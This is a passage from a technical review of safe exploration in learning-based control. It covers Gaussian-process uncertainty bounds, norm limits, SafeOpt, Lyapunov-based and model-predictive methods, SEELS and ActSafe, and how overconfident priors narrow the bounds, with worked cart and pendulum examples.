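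The formula printed in 2021 omits the division by √λ that the 2024 paper includes, so implementing it as printed can give bounds that are too narrow. Suppose that f is zero, so that B = 0 is correct, and that one measurement with standard normal noise is taken at a point z where k(z,z) = 1. With λ = 0.01 and an allowed failure probability of δ = 10%, the 2021 formula gives a half-width of 0.23 at z, and the error exceeds it about 82% of the time. The 2024 formula gives a half-width of 3.0.

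In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe drew 50 functions of known norm and fitted a GP to 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With the correct kernel, their bound never failed. The average factor for the squared exponential kernel ranged from 4.2 for δ = 10% to 4.9 for δ = 0.01%, close to the fixed values that many practitioners had been using without proof. These tests confirm the theorem when the designer knows B, but they don't show how a designer could find B.

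Later work has mostly refined the noise term. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) lets it depend on the variance of the noise, while *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still uses the averaging argument described above. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) avoids multiplying the standard deviation, but its tightest bounds rely on the properties of specific kernels, so the designer's choice of kernel still matters.

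### Valid on average, or for one fixed system

Srinivas and colleagues also proved a bound without any B. For a finite set D of candidate points, its factor is

$$\sqrt{2\ln\!\big(|D|\,\pi^2 t^2/(6\delta)\big)} .$$

B is absent because this is a Bayesian bound, whose probability is over both the draw of f from the GP and the noise. The intervals are right for the stated share of systems if real systems follow the designer's prior. The bounds with B are frequentist and hold for any fixed function whose norm is at most B, with only the noise being random. Neither result implies the other, since a draw from the GPs in common use almost surely has infinite norm.

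Suppose the motor strength b of the cart from the previous section has a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The controller gives one command of 0.2, normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 disturbs the result, and Bayes' rule gives a 95% interval for b. Over many carts with motors drawn from the prior, 95% of these intervals contain the true b. This average can hide differences between carts, because the rate for a single cart depends on its motor strength.

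| True motor strength b | How often the 95% interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 11% |

A factory that ships thousands of carts might accept the average error rate. But the operator of a cart with b = 2 would get a wrong interval nearly nine times out of ten, and repeating the experiment from the same prior would not help. A frequentist bound also applies to this cart if B is large enough to include b = 2, but the designer has to choose B without data from this cart.

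### Learned features and their two assumptions

Lew and colleagues replace the kernel with a limited number of features, which makes the prior easier to inspect. Their model is $\theta^\top\phi(x,u)$, where θ contains one weight for each of the d features. The prior on θ is normal with mean $\bar\theta_0$ and covariance $\sigma^2\Lambda_0^{-1}$, where σ describes the noise. The matrix $\Lambda_0$ represents confidence, so the larger it is in some direction, the less the weights vary in that direction under the prior.

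Their capacity assumption is that the features can represent the truth. For every possible payload ξ there must be weights $\theta^*(\xi)$ with

$$\theta^*(\xi)^\top \phi(x,u) = g(x,u,\xi) \quad \text{for all permitted } x \text{ and } u .$$

The calibration assumption concerns the size of the prior. With probability at least $1-\delta_i$ over the payloads, the true weights must lie in an ellipsoid around the prior mean:

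$$(\theta^*-\bar\theta_0)^\top \Lambda_0\, (\theta^*-\bar\theta_0) \le \sigma^2 \chi^2_d(1-\delta_i).$$

$\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. If the true weights were drawn from the prior, the ellipsoid would contain them with exactly the required probability. Lew and colleagues need only this one region to be large enough, a weaker condition than calibration at every probability level.

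Together, the two assumptions bound the RKHS norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean by $B=\sqrt{\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)}$. With ten features and $\delta_i$ = 1%, $B$ is 4.8. A designer who uses a GP must specify such a bound directly, while Lew and colleagues obtain the ellipsoid by training on other systems.

Online, each measurement adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to the confidence matrix, which becomes $\Lambda_t$, and linear regression updates the estimate to $\bar\theta_t$. Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the measured feature vectors. If the capacity assumption holds, the error is

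$$\bar\theta_t - \theta^* = \Lambda_t^{-1}\Phi^\top\varepsilon \;-\; \Lambda_t^{-1}\Lambda_0\,(\theta^*-\bar\theta_0).$$

The error again consists of a noise part and a prior part. Theorem 1 limits them separately and concludes that the true weights lie in the ellipsoid $\|\theta-\bar\theta_t\|_{\Lambda_t}\le\beta_t$ at all times, with probability at least $1-2\delta_i$, where $\|a\|_\Lambda=\sqrt{a^\top\Lambda a}$ and

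$$\beta_t = \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(\Lambda_t)^{1/2}}{\delta_i\,\det(\Lambda_0)^{1/2}}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\;\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)}\,\right).$$

The second square root must cover both the chi-squared quantile and the ratio of eigenvalues, because the calibration assumption bounds a squared distance and the proof uses the distance itself. With ten features and $\delta_i$ = 1%, leaving the quantile outside the root makes the prior term 4.8 times too large.

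The theorem adapts a linear-bandit result from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which assumes weights of length at most S and obtains the same noise term, with S√λ in place of the chi-squared term. Before learning starts, the determinants cancel, and Lew and colleagues observe that the eigenvalue term then dominates β. They found their bounds most conservative in this early phase. Part of the excess comes from the proof. Since $\Lambda_t$ is never smaller than $\Lambda_0$ in any direction, the eigenvalue ratio can be replaced by 1 whenever it exceeds 1.

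In *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) fit the initial weights to measurements collected in advance instead of starting from a trained prior. They acknowledge that this estimate could be arbitrarily bad, in which case safe learning is impossible. They therefore assume that the true weights lie in a ball around the estimate and that every model in the ball predicts the dynamics to within a small error. The guarantee therefore allows the function that should stay above zero in safe states to fall below zero by an amount proportional to this error.

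### A failure budget with two halves

Lew and colleagues divide the accepted failure probability δ equally among the n state variables and then split each share in two, so $\delta_i=\delta/(2n)$. The robot arm has six state variables, so with δ = 10%, each gets 0.83% for a payload outside the prior ellipsoid and 0.83% for misleading noise. By Boole's inequality, the totals are at most 5% for the prior and 5% for the noise.

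One of the two halves covers noise, which is drawn afresh in every run, so an arm that was unlucky once will probably be luckier next time with the same load. The other covers whether the load's weights lie in the prior ellipsoid, which is settled when the arm picks up the load. Among 1,000 arms with different loads, up to 50 may start with weights outside the ellipsoid, and no later measurement can lower this number. The same arms will have weights outside it again whenever they begin a run with the same load and prior.

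The guarantee therefore mixes the Bayesian and frequentist views. If a load is inside the ellipsoid, the guarantee holds for that load, and only noise can break it. The claim that most loads are inside is an average over the distribution of loads. If the arm later works in a warehouse with heavier goods, the 5% no longer applies, even though the program's formulas still give the same output.

The equal split is a convenient choice, since the proof requires only that the two parts add up to at most δ. An engineer could reserve 1% for the prior and 9% for the noise, but would then need an ellipsoid that contains 99% of loads instead of 95%.

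### When data wash out a wrong prior

The error formula also shows how regression can recover from a wrong prior. With a single weight, the prior's contribution to the error is $(\Lambda_0/\Lambda_t)$ times the initial error, so it falls in proportion to $1/\Lambda_t$. The allowance for noise falls more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{\Lambda_t}$, so it eventually exceeds the remaining error from the prior, and the interval contains the truth again.

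Suppose the cart now has a strong motor, with b = 3. The prior is centred on 1 and puts b between 0.5 and 1.5 with 99% probability. Each disturbance is at most 0.05, so σ = 0.05, and δ is 2%, half of which is allotted to the prior. The controller alternates commands of 0.2 and −0.2, and the actual disturbances are set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The third column follows from Theorem 1. The last column contains the values that lie in every interval so far.

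| Measurements | Estimate of b | Interval from Theorem 1 | Overlap of all intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.09 to 2.09 | −0.09 to 2.09 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.45 to 2.73 | 1.45 to 2.09 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.06 to 2.94 | 2.06 to 2.09 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 2.16 to 2.97 | empty |
| 8 | 2.66 | 2.30 to 3.01 | empty |
| 100 | 2.97 | 2.87 to 3.07 | empty |

The regression interval first contains the true value after eight measurements. It starts out wider than the prior's range because Theorem 1 includes a noise allowance from the start, but the extra width is too small to cover the true value here.

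The controller recovers from an overconfident prior only where it gathers data. Suppose the floor slopes beyond x = 0.7, and a second feature, zero on the flat part, describes the slope. Movements on the flat part never change the estimate of the slope or its uncertainty. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda_t$ therefore cannot rise above the prior's confidence about the slope, so the prior term in β need not shrink to zero. If the prior is overconfident about the slope, it will be just as overconfident when the cart first reaches the slope.

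A GP with too small a B can recover in a similar way. The formula for the mean does not include B, so the mean can still approach the true function where measurements are dense. The noise term in β also grows as the controller gathers information, and may eventually make up for the shortfall in B. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, because its guarantee applies only to functions with a norm of at most B.

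### When the mistake is permanent

Regression cannot correct for features that cannot represent the true dynamics. Suppose the motor's real effect is 2u + 5u³, but the model contains only a multiple of u. Commands of ±0.2 move the cart by ±0.44, which fits b = 2.2 perfectly, and repeating them enough makes the interval around 2.2 arbitrarily narrow. At position 0 the controller then certifies a command of about 0.43, which takes the cart to about 1.27, past its limit of 1. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval further without correcting the model. Lew and colleagues suggest relaxing the capacity assumption to allow a small approximation error, which would make the sets larger, but they leave the analysis to later work.

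A kernel can fail in the same way if its lengthscale is too long. The bump exp(−z²/2) has norm 1 under a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1. With lengthscale 1.5 its norm is infinite, so no B is large enough. With lengthscale 0.5 the norm is 1.23. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe therefore recommend erring toward short lengthscales. They leave B unchanged when the lengthscale is shortened, but the norm can rise, as it does here. It is therefore safer to choose B for the kernel actually in use.

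Their 2021 experiments also included the dangerous case, where the true lengthscale was 0.2 and the model assumed 0.5. The bound failed more often than it should for 6 of 50 functions at δ = 1%, and for 13 of 50 at δ = 0.01%. They also derived a wider bound for a kernel that differs from the right one by at most a known amount. Its width stays above zero even where the GP's standard deviation is zero, because the true function may lie outside the space the GP can represent. This bound contained every function in the experiment, but its average width was about 95. For comparison, a function of norm 2 under a kernel with k(z,z) = 1 always stays between −2 and 2, even without data.

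Some algorithms make a temporary mistake permanent by combining bounds over time. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for safe Bayesian optimization, keeps at each point only the overlap of all bounds computed so far, as Fiedler and colleagues describe. This narrows the intervals without discarding any true value if all the bounds are valid together, but a single wrong bound permanently excludes the true value at that point. The last column of the table shows the result for the cart. After five measurements, the controller's estimate of b has a stated uncertainty of 0.03 but an actual error of about 0.9, and after the sixth, no value of b satisfies all the bounds.

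The confidence sets in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) depend on the prior in two ways. Each set consists of the weights that lie both in the original ball of radius B and in an ellipsoid computed from data, and the ellipsoid's size also depends on B. Weights outside the ball remain excluded at every step, however well they fit the data.

In ordinary optimization, a wrong prior may be good enough if data eventually correct it. Srinivas and colleagues note that when B is unknown, a program can start with a guess and keep doubling it, since a wrong guess only reduces the reward. A controller with hard safety limits cannot do this. In the table, the cart stays safe for its first eight steps only because it moves cautiously. The first interval would have allowed a command of 0.455, which would have taken the cart to 1.36 before the regression received any measurements.

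## How do algorithms turn uncertainty bounds into safe actions?

An uncertainty bound limits where the system can be after one step. Before acting, a controller also has to work out where a whole plan could lead and whether it could still get back to safety from there. Most safe exploration algorithms do this in a loop:

1. Compute the uncertainty bound from the prior model and the data so far.
2. For each candidate plan, predict every trajectory that the bound allows. Control engineers call the resulting band of possible states a tube.
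3. Discard the plan if any trajectory in the tube leaves the safe region, or ends outside a smaller set of states where the controller knows how to stay safe.
4. Among the remaining plans, choose the one that promises the most information.
5. Carry out the plan, add the measurements to the data and start again.

On the first pass, everything before step 5 rests on assumptions. The bound and the tube come from the prior, and the designer has declared the set in step 3 safe. An error in the first three steps can damage the machine, while a poor choice in step 4 only wastes time, provided that the remaining plans really are safe.

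The requirement to return matters because a plan can satisfy every limit through its last step and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car may stay in its lane throughout the predicted two seconds but enter the next bend too fast to remain in the lane.

### Tuning a controller with SafeOpt

Controller tuning needs only a simple version of the loop, because a trial with parameters x yields one number f(x) and there is no trajectory to predict. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt for such problems in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tried it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

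A trial is safe if f(x) is at least $J_{\min}$. Let $l_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ be the lower and upper bounds on f(x) after t trials, and let D be the set of candidate parameters. The designer supplies an initial safe set $S_0$ and a Lipschitz constant L for f. With d(x,x′) as the distance between two points, the safe set grows by the rule

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge J_{\min}\}.$$

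If the lower bound at a tested point is 0.6 above the threshold and the assumed Lipschitz constant L is 2, the algorithm treats every point within a distance of 0.3 as safe. If the true constant is 3, f could be as much as 0.3 below the threshold at that distance.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for potential maximizers, which might be the best safe parameters, and potential expanders, which might make new parameters safe:

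$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')\},$$

$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge J_{\min} \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t\}.$$

The algorithm next tests the point in $M_t \cup G_t$ with the widest interval $u_t(x) - l_t(x)$. It uses the lower bound to determine which points are safe and the upper bound to determine which are worth testing. A lower bound that is too high can lead to an unsafe trial, whereas an upper bound that is too high leads to some disappointing ones.

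Engineers rarely know the Lipschitz constant $L$, and Fiedler and colleagues note that some popular variants do without it, including the one in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). This variant counts every point whose lower bound reaches $J_{\min}$ as safe. To find expanders, it checks whether a new measurement at a point could make other points count as safe. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes the calculation, which adds an artificial observation to an auxiliary GP and recomputes the bounds. The 2023 paper also uses a separate GP for each constraint, and a trial must satisfy every constraint.

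Without L, the kernel alone determines how far from a tested point other points can be certified as safe. Suppose that $J_{\min}=0$, the kernel is squared exponential with variance 1, and the bound is the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. One noise-free measurement of 1 then certifies every point within a distance of 0.47 if the lengthscale is 1, and within 0.94 if it is 2. But a function with norm 2 under the kernel with lengthscale 1 can equal 1 at the measured point and about −0.7 at a distance of 0.94. If the designer chooses a lengthscale of 2 for such a function, the second trial may be unsafe even though the first was safe and measured without noise.

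### A growing region of stability

SafeOpt requires resetting the machine before each trial, and its results apply to one task. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead learn the dynamics and define safety as the ability to return to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright.

These algorithms use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. Let V(c) be the set of states where v(x) ≤ c. If a policy π lowers v at each step from every state in V(c) except the target, then V(c) is a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in V(c) never leaves it and eventually reaches the target.

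The true next state is unknown, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on v there,

$$\bar v_n(x,u) = v(\mu_{n-1}(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u),$$

where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of v. It checks a grid of states in which no state is further than τ from a grid point. At each grid point in V(c), it requires

$$\bar v_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

The last term covers the states between grid points, and $L_{\Delta v}$ depends on the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy.

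For example, let v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, so that $L_v = 2$. If the model predicts a move from 0.8 to 0.7 with an error of at most 0.05, then v falls from 0.64 to at most 0.59, and the state passes the check if the grid is fine enough. But if the real error is 0.12, the next state may be 0.82, which would raise v to 0.67.

The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest certified region, $V(c_n)$. It may then try, in any state x of that region, any input u for which $\bar v_n(x,u) \le c_n$, because the system will land back inside the region and the policy can take over. It measures the state-input pair with the widest interval among those that meet this condition. The new data narrow the intervals, so more states pass the test and the region grows.

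The algorithm starts by accepting the initial safe set without testing it. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse, the initial interval for v at the next state lies below v(x) by the required margin for every pair in this set, and is unbounded for every other pair. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm keeps only the overlap of successive intervals, so no measurement can remove a pair that the designer wrongly included.

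In 2017 the method improved a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum using 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. The prior mean was based on too low a mass and no friction. Unlike the theory, the experiment fixed β at 2, which gives a guarantee for each state separately instead of all states together. The rule for choosing measurements also relies on the system being able to reach any state in the certified region, whereas methods published in 2025, described below, plan how to reach an informative state under uncertain dynamics.

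### Planning a way back

In model predictive control, a controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one and plans again from the new state. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) also require every plan to end in a set $X_{\text{safe}}$, where a known backup controller can keep the system forever.

To check the condition, the algorithm surrounds the possible states at each step with an ellipsoid $R_t$. The state is known at the start, so $R_0$ is a single point. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the algorithm moves $R_t$ through a linear approximation of the known dynamics h and then enlarges the result, in each state variable, by

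$$\beta_n \sigma_{n-1}(\bar z) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, r^2 + L_g\, r .$$

Here $\bar z$ is the centre of the ellipsoid together with the planned input, and r is the largest distance from the centre to a state in the ellipsoid. The terms account for the model's uncertainty at the centre, the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out, and the change in the unknown part g between the centre and the edge. On the first step r is zero, so only the term for the model's uncertainty remains. After that, a larger ellipsoid also increases the allowance for the next step.

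A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last lies in $X_{\text{safe}}$. If the controller finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the previous plan into $X_{\text{safe}}$ and then switches to the backup controller. If the bounds are valid and the initial state is in $X_{\text{safe}}$, it follows by induction that there is a safe way to continue at every step.

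In their 2018 simulations of a pendulum, Koller and colleagues compared plans of one to five steps. With one step, the controller could barely leave the safe set and soon stopped gaining information. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into $X_{\text{safe}}$, which made the controller too cautious, especially early on, when it had little data.

The experiment was easier to start than it would be on a new machine. The controller began with 25 measurements collected inside $X_{\text{safe}}$ under the backup controller, and Koller and colleagues constructed $X_{\text{safe}}$ from the true region of attraction, which an engineer would not know. As in the 2017 study, they fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative.

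### How small errors grow

Suppose that a model's error is at most ε at each step, and that two states can move apart by a factor of at most L per step under the same policy. After the first step, the predicted and true states differ by at most ε. The next step stretches this gap to at most Lε and adds a new error of up to ε. After H steps the gap is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

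The analysis in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses the same sum, with the noise limit added to ε. The sum depends heavily on whether L is above or below 1.

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 113 | 6,649 |

Suppose the prior puts the one-step error at 0.010 when it is 0.012, and L = 1.2. After 20 steps, the tube extends 1.87 to either side of the prediction, but the true state may be 2.24 away. The shortfall has grown from 0.002 to 0.37. Once the system has left the tube, the controller's later predictions are for states the system is not in.

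Replanning from a measured state resets this gap to zero at every step, which might seem to solve the problem. But the controller needs the long prediction to judge whether there is a way back, and it may find out too late that there is none. Consider an unstable system

$$x' = ax + u, \qquad |u| \le 0.1,$$

which must stay within |x| ≤ 1. The prior puts a between 1.0 and 1.1, and the true value is 1.2. The states with |x| ≤ 0.45 form the initial safe set, and the system really can stay there.

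The controller starts at 0.45 and considers one exploratory push outward with u = 0.1. According to the prior, this takes the system to 0.595 at most, and four steps of full braking then bring it back into the safe set, so the controller approves the plan. The push actually takes the system to 0.64, only 0.045 above the bound. Without noise, the controller can compute the true value of a from this single measurement. But with a = 1.2, full braking cannot bring the system back from any state beyond 0.5. The system drifts outward and crosses the limit seven steps later, even though the controller now has a perfect model. Similarly, an inverted pendulum with a weak motor falls once it passes a certain angle, whatever the motor does.

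Koller and colleagues plan with feedback rules that can keep errors from growing by pushing the system back toward the centre of each ellipsoid. If this brings L down to 0.9, the total error never exceeds ten times the one-step error. But the feedback needs spare force, and in the example the controller was already braking as hard as it could.

### One payload for the whole trajectory

Koller and colleagues assume the worst case separately at every step, which can make the tube much wider than necessary. For example, the cart from the earlier sections has a motor strength b between 0.5 and 2.5, and each disturbance is at most 0.05. Suppose the controller plans a command of 0.2 followed by −0.2. The two commanded movements cancel whatever b is, so the cart ends within 0.1 of its starting point. If each step is treated separately, the bound must allow for a strong motor on the way out and a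 weak one on the way back, so the guarantee is only that the cart ends within 0.5 of its starting point.

Lew and colleagues avoid this by using the same parameters θ for the whole trajectory. Their tube contains every path that some θ in the current confidence set could produce, combined with any permitted sequence of disturbances. Their algorithm, SEELS (Sequential Exploration and Exploitation for Learning Safely), works as follows:

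1. The robot starts in an initial safe set $X_0$, where a known controller can hold it for every possible payload.
2. The algorithm looks for a plan whose whole tube avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal region. If it finds one, the robot carries it out and the task is over.
3. Otherwise it looks for exploratory plans of different lengths whose tubes stay safe and end in $X_0$, and selects the most informative.
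4. The robot carries out this plan, the algorithm updates the confidence set, and the loop begins again.

The algorithm rates the information from a state and input by

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \ln\!\big(1 + \phi_i^\top \Lambda_{i,t}^{-1} \phi_i\big),$$

where i runs over the state variables. This number is large when the features point in a direction in which the weights are still uncertain. It does not depend on the measured values, so like the GP variance it cannot reveal that the prior is wrong.

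An exploratory plan always exists, because the robot can take one step under the known controller and remain in $X_0$. If the goal is unreachable, for instance because an obstacle blocks the only path, the robot keeps exploring near $X_0$ and the guarantee still holds.

The first exploratory plan relies on the prior more heavily than it would in Koller and colleagues' method, because the robot carries out the whole plan before updating the model. In the simulations, it did so without feedback. The tube is also narrower because the method assumes that the parameters stay fixed. If the cart's motor weakened between the two commands, the movements would no longer cancel, and the guarantee of 0.1 could fail.

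The exact tube is too hard to compute, so Lew and colleagues sample parameters and disturbances, simulate the resulting paths and take the convex hull of the states at each step. They report that this is fast enough for planning, but a finite number of samples gives no safety guarantee. Sampling can miss the most extreme path, so the computed tube may be slightly too narrow even when the prior is valid. They rejected methods based on Lipschitz constants because, even with the true constants, these would never have certified a path to the goal in their systems.

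### Optimistic about information, pessimistic about safety

The next two methods judge safety by the worst model in the uncertainty set and information by the most promising one. In reinforcement learning, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, let a policy run for a whole episode of T steps and add up the costs of unsafe behaviour. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost $J_c$ is at most d. Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of dynamics still considered possible. In the exploration phase, the practical version of the algorithm solves

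$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f \in \mathcal F_n}\; \mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(x_t,u_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f') \le d .$$

The model f is the one under which the policy would visit the most uncertain places, and f′ is the one under which it would incur the highest cost. If f is wrong, the episode may yield less information than hoped, but if $\mathcal F_n$ leaves out the true dynamics, the real cost may exceed d. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches from pure exploration to the actual task under the same safety condition.

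With GP models, ActSafe stayed safe throughout ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone was unsafe on both tasks. The theory guarantees a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes, but the bound on this number grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so it gives little idea of how long exploration takes in practice.

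The safety condition is weaker than the ones above because a limit on expected cost allows a rare episode with a very high cost if the others have low costs. For simulated robots that see only camera images, As and colleagues replace the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, and they acknowledge that untrained networks cannot ensure safety. They therefore allow 200,000 warm-up steps, less than 5% of all the data, without penalties for unsafe behaviour. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the methods it was compared with. However, a machine that must be safe from its first action would need warm-up data from a simulator or from supervised operation.

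*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) achieves stricter safety in a single run without resets. Each plan must keep the system inside its limits and end in a safe set for every model in $\mathcal F_n$. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also reach a place where the uncertainty bound is at least $\varepsilon_d$ wide.

The real system may never reach that place, because the controller cannot steer it precisely. But the attempt still pays off. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the system gets near the uncertain place and measures there. If it strays far from the plan, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the controller has collected data there too. To guarantee at least one measurement where the width is $\varepsilon_c$ or more, the controller has to aim for

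$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w\,(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (L + L_w)^i ,$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the noise limit, H is the length of the plan and $L_w$ limits how quickly the width changes between neighbouring states. With L = 1, $L_w$ = 0.2, ten steps and no noise, a controller that wants a width of 0.01 has to aim for a place with a width of about 0.06. With noise of up to 0.01, it has to aim for 0.11.

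Each such measurement reduces the remaining uncertainty, so exploration must end after a finite number of plans. By then, the controller can certify every policy that is safe with a chosen margin and connected to the starting policies through other safe ones. It cannot certify a safe policy that it could reach only through unsafe ones.

The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires. It compares the best reward possible under any remaining model with the reward it can guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. It always keeps a way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it. In simulations of a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, it accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored everything first. Planning one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds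 on a laptop processor.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) covers systems so random that the same control can produce very different paths. For each control, its algorithm estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at a given time and the probability that it ends in a region from which it can be reset. The algorithm then tests the most uncertain control among those whose lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

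The safety probability applies to each moment separately, so with a threshold of 90%, more than a tenth of the paths could leave the safe region at some point. In simulation, strict thresholds also meant that the method learned little about the controls it was not allowed to test. After 1,000 rounds with thresholds of 90%, the mean squared error of its safety predictions across all controls was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when it could try any control.

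### What each method assumes before the first action

| Method | Known to be safe | Known way to stay safe or return | Assumed about the unknown function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues | at least one choice of parameters | reset after each trial | norm limit, Lipschitz constant |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | a small region around the target | policy that stabilizes the system there | norm limit, Lipschitz constants; a Lyapunov function is given |
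| Koller and colleagues | the set $X_{\text{safe}}$ | backup controller | norm limit, Lipschitz constants |
| SEELS, Lew and colleagues | the set $X_0$ | controller that works for every payload | features can represent it, prior ellipsoid is large enough, disturbances are limited |
| ActSafe, As and colleagues | at least one policy with expected cost of at most d | a new episode | norm limit, Lipschitz constants, normal noise |
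| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | a set that may grow with data | controller that works for every model in $\mathcal F_n$ | norm limit, Lipschitz constants, noise limit |
| *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* | at least one control | at least one control that ends where a reset is possible | smoothness, norm limits for both probabilities |

SEELS is the only method in the table without an explicit norm limit, but its prior ellipsoid implies one. Where a norm limit is given, the Lipschitz constant of the unknown function often follows from that limit and the kernel, so an error in the limit can make the constant wrong too.

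The starting sets could protect against a wrong prior, but only if they do not depend on that prior themselves. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* suggests constructing the safe set by sampling models from $\mathcal F_n$ and finding a Lyapunov function that works for all of them. If the true dynamics lie outside $\mathcal F_0$, the controller may then plan an unsafe excursion and a return to a set in which it cannot keep the real system. Months of observing the machine under an existing controller provide better evidence for a starting set, because that evidence comes from the machine itself. But it covers only the states the machine has visited, and the first exploratory action is meant to go beyond them.

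## What happens when the prior is overconfident?

An overconfident prior makes the uncertainty bound too narrow, so the controller certifies actions that may be unsafe. In GP-based methods, the width of the bound depends on numbers the designer chooses in advance: the kernel's lengthscale and variance, the norm limit B and the multiplier β. An error in any of them can lead to an unsafe trial.

### Four ways to make the bound too narrow

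Take again SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, with a safety threshold of 0 and a single noise-free trial that gave a value of 1. At distance r from that trial, the GP predicts $k = e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$ with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1-k^2}$, where ℓ is the lengthscale and s² the prior variance. The lower bound $k-\beta s\sqrt{1-k^2}$ stays at or above zero up to the distance

$$r = \ell\,\sqrt{\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{(\beta s)^2}\Big)} .$$

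Let the true function have a norm of 4 under the kernel with ℓ = 1 and s = 1. Without noise, the correct multiplier is β = B = 4. Each of the other rows changes one setting. The last column gives the lowest value a function with this norm could have at the edge of the certified range.

| Setting | Certified distance | Lowest possible value there |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Lengthscale 2 instead of 1 | 0.49 | −0.91 |
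| s = 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.47 | −0.84 |
| Norm limit 2 instead of 4 | 0.47 | −0.84 |
| β fixed at 3 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| β fixed at 2 | 0.47 | −0.84 |

A lengthscale that is too long allows too large a next step. It also distorts the choice of what to measure, because SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest interval, and a long lengthscale shrinks the intervals at untested points.

A prior variance that is too small narrows every interval, most of all where there are no data. In a method that plans trajectories, this affects the first exploratory movement most. Halving s gives the same result in the table as halving B, because it doubles the function's norm under the kernel. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) relates the steepest slope that is plausible under the prior to the ratio s/ℓ. Doubling the lengthscale ℓ therefore causes the same error about steepness as halving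 s.

If the norm bound is too low, the interval is too narrow by that shortfall times the standard deviation. The error is largest at the border of the explored region, where SafeOpt searches for new safe parameters.

Fixing β at a round number removes the norm limit from the calculation. If the function were a random draw from the GP, the chance that the lower bound at any single point is too high would be 2.3% for β = 2, 0.13% for β = 3 and 0.003% for β = 4. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. If 30 trials with β = 2 all had their lower bound exactly at the threshold and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50%. Most trials are further from the threshold, so the real risk is lower, but it still grows with the length of the run.

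Such values are the norm in practice. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations with β = 2, 3 and 4. In 2024, they knew of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that computed the derived value. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) still found that most practical applications use a constant such as 2 or 3.

### How often the bound fails

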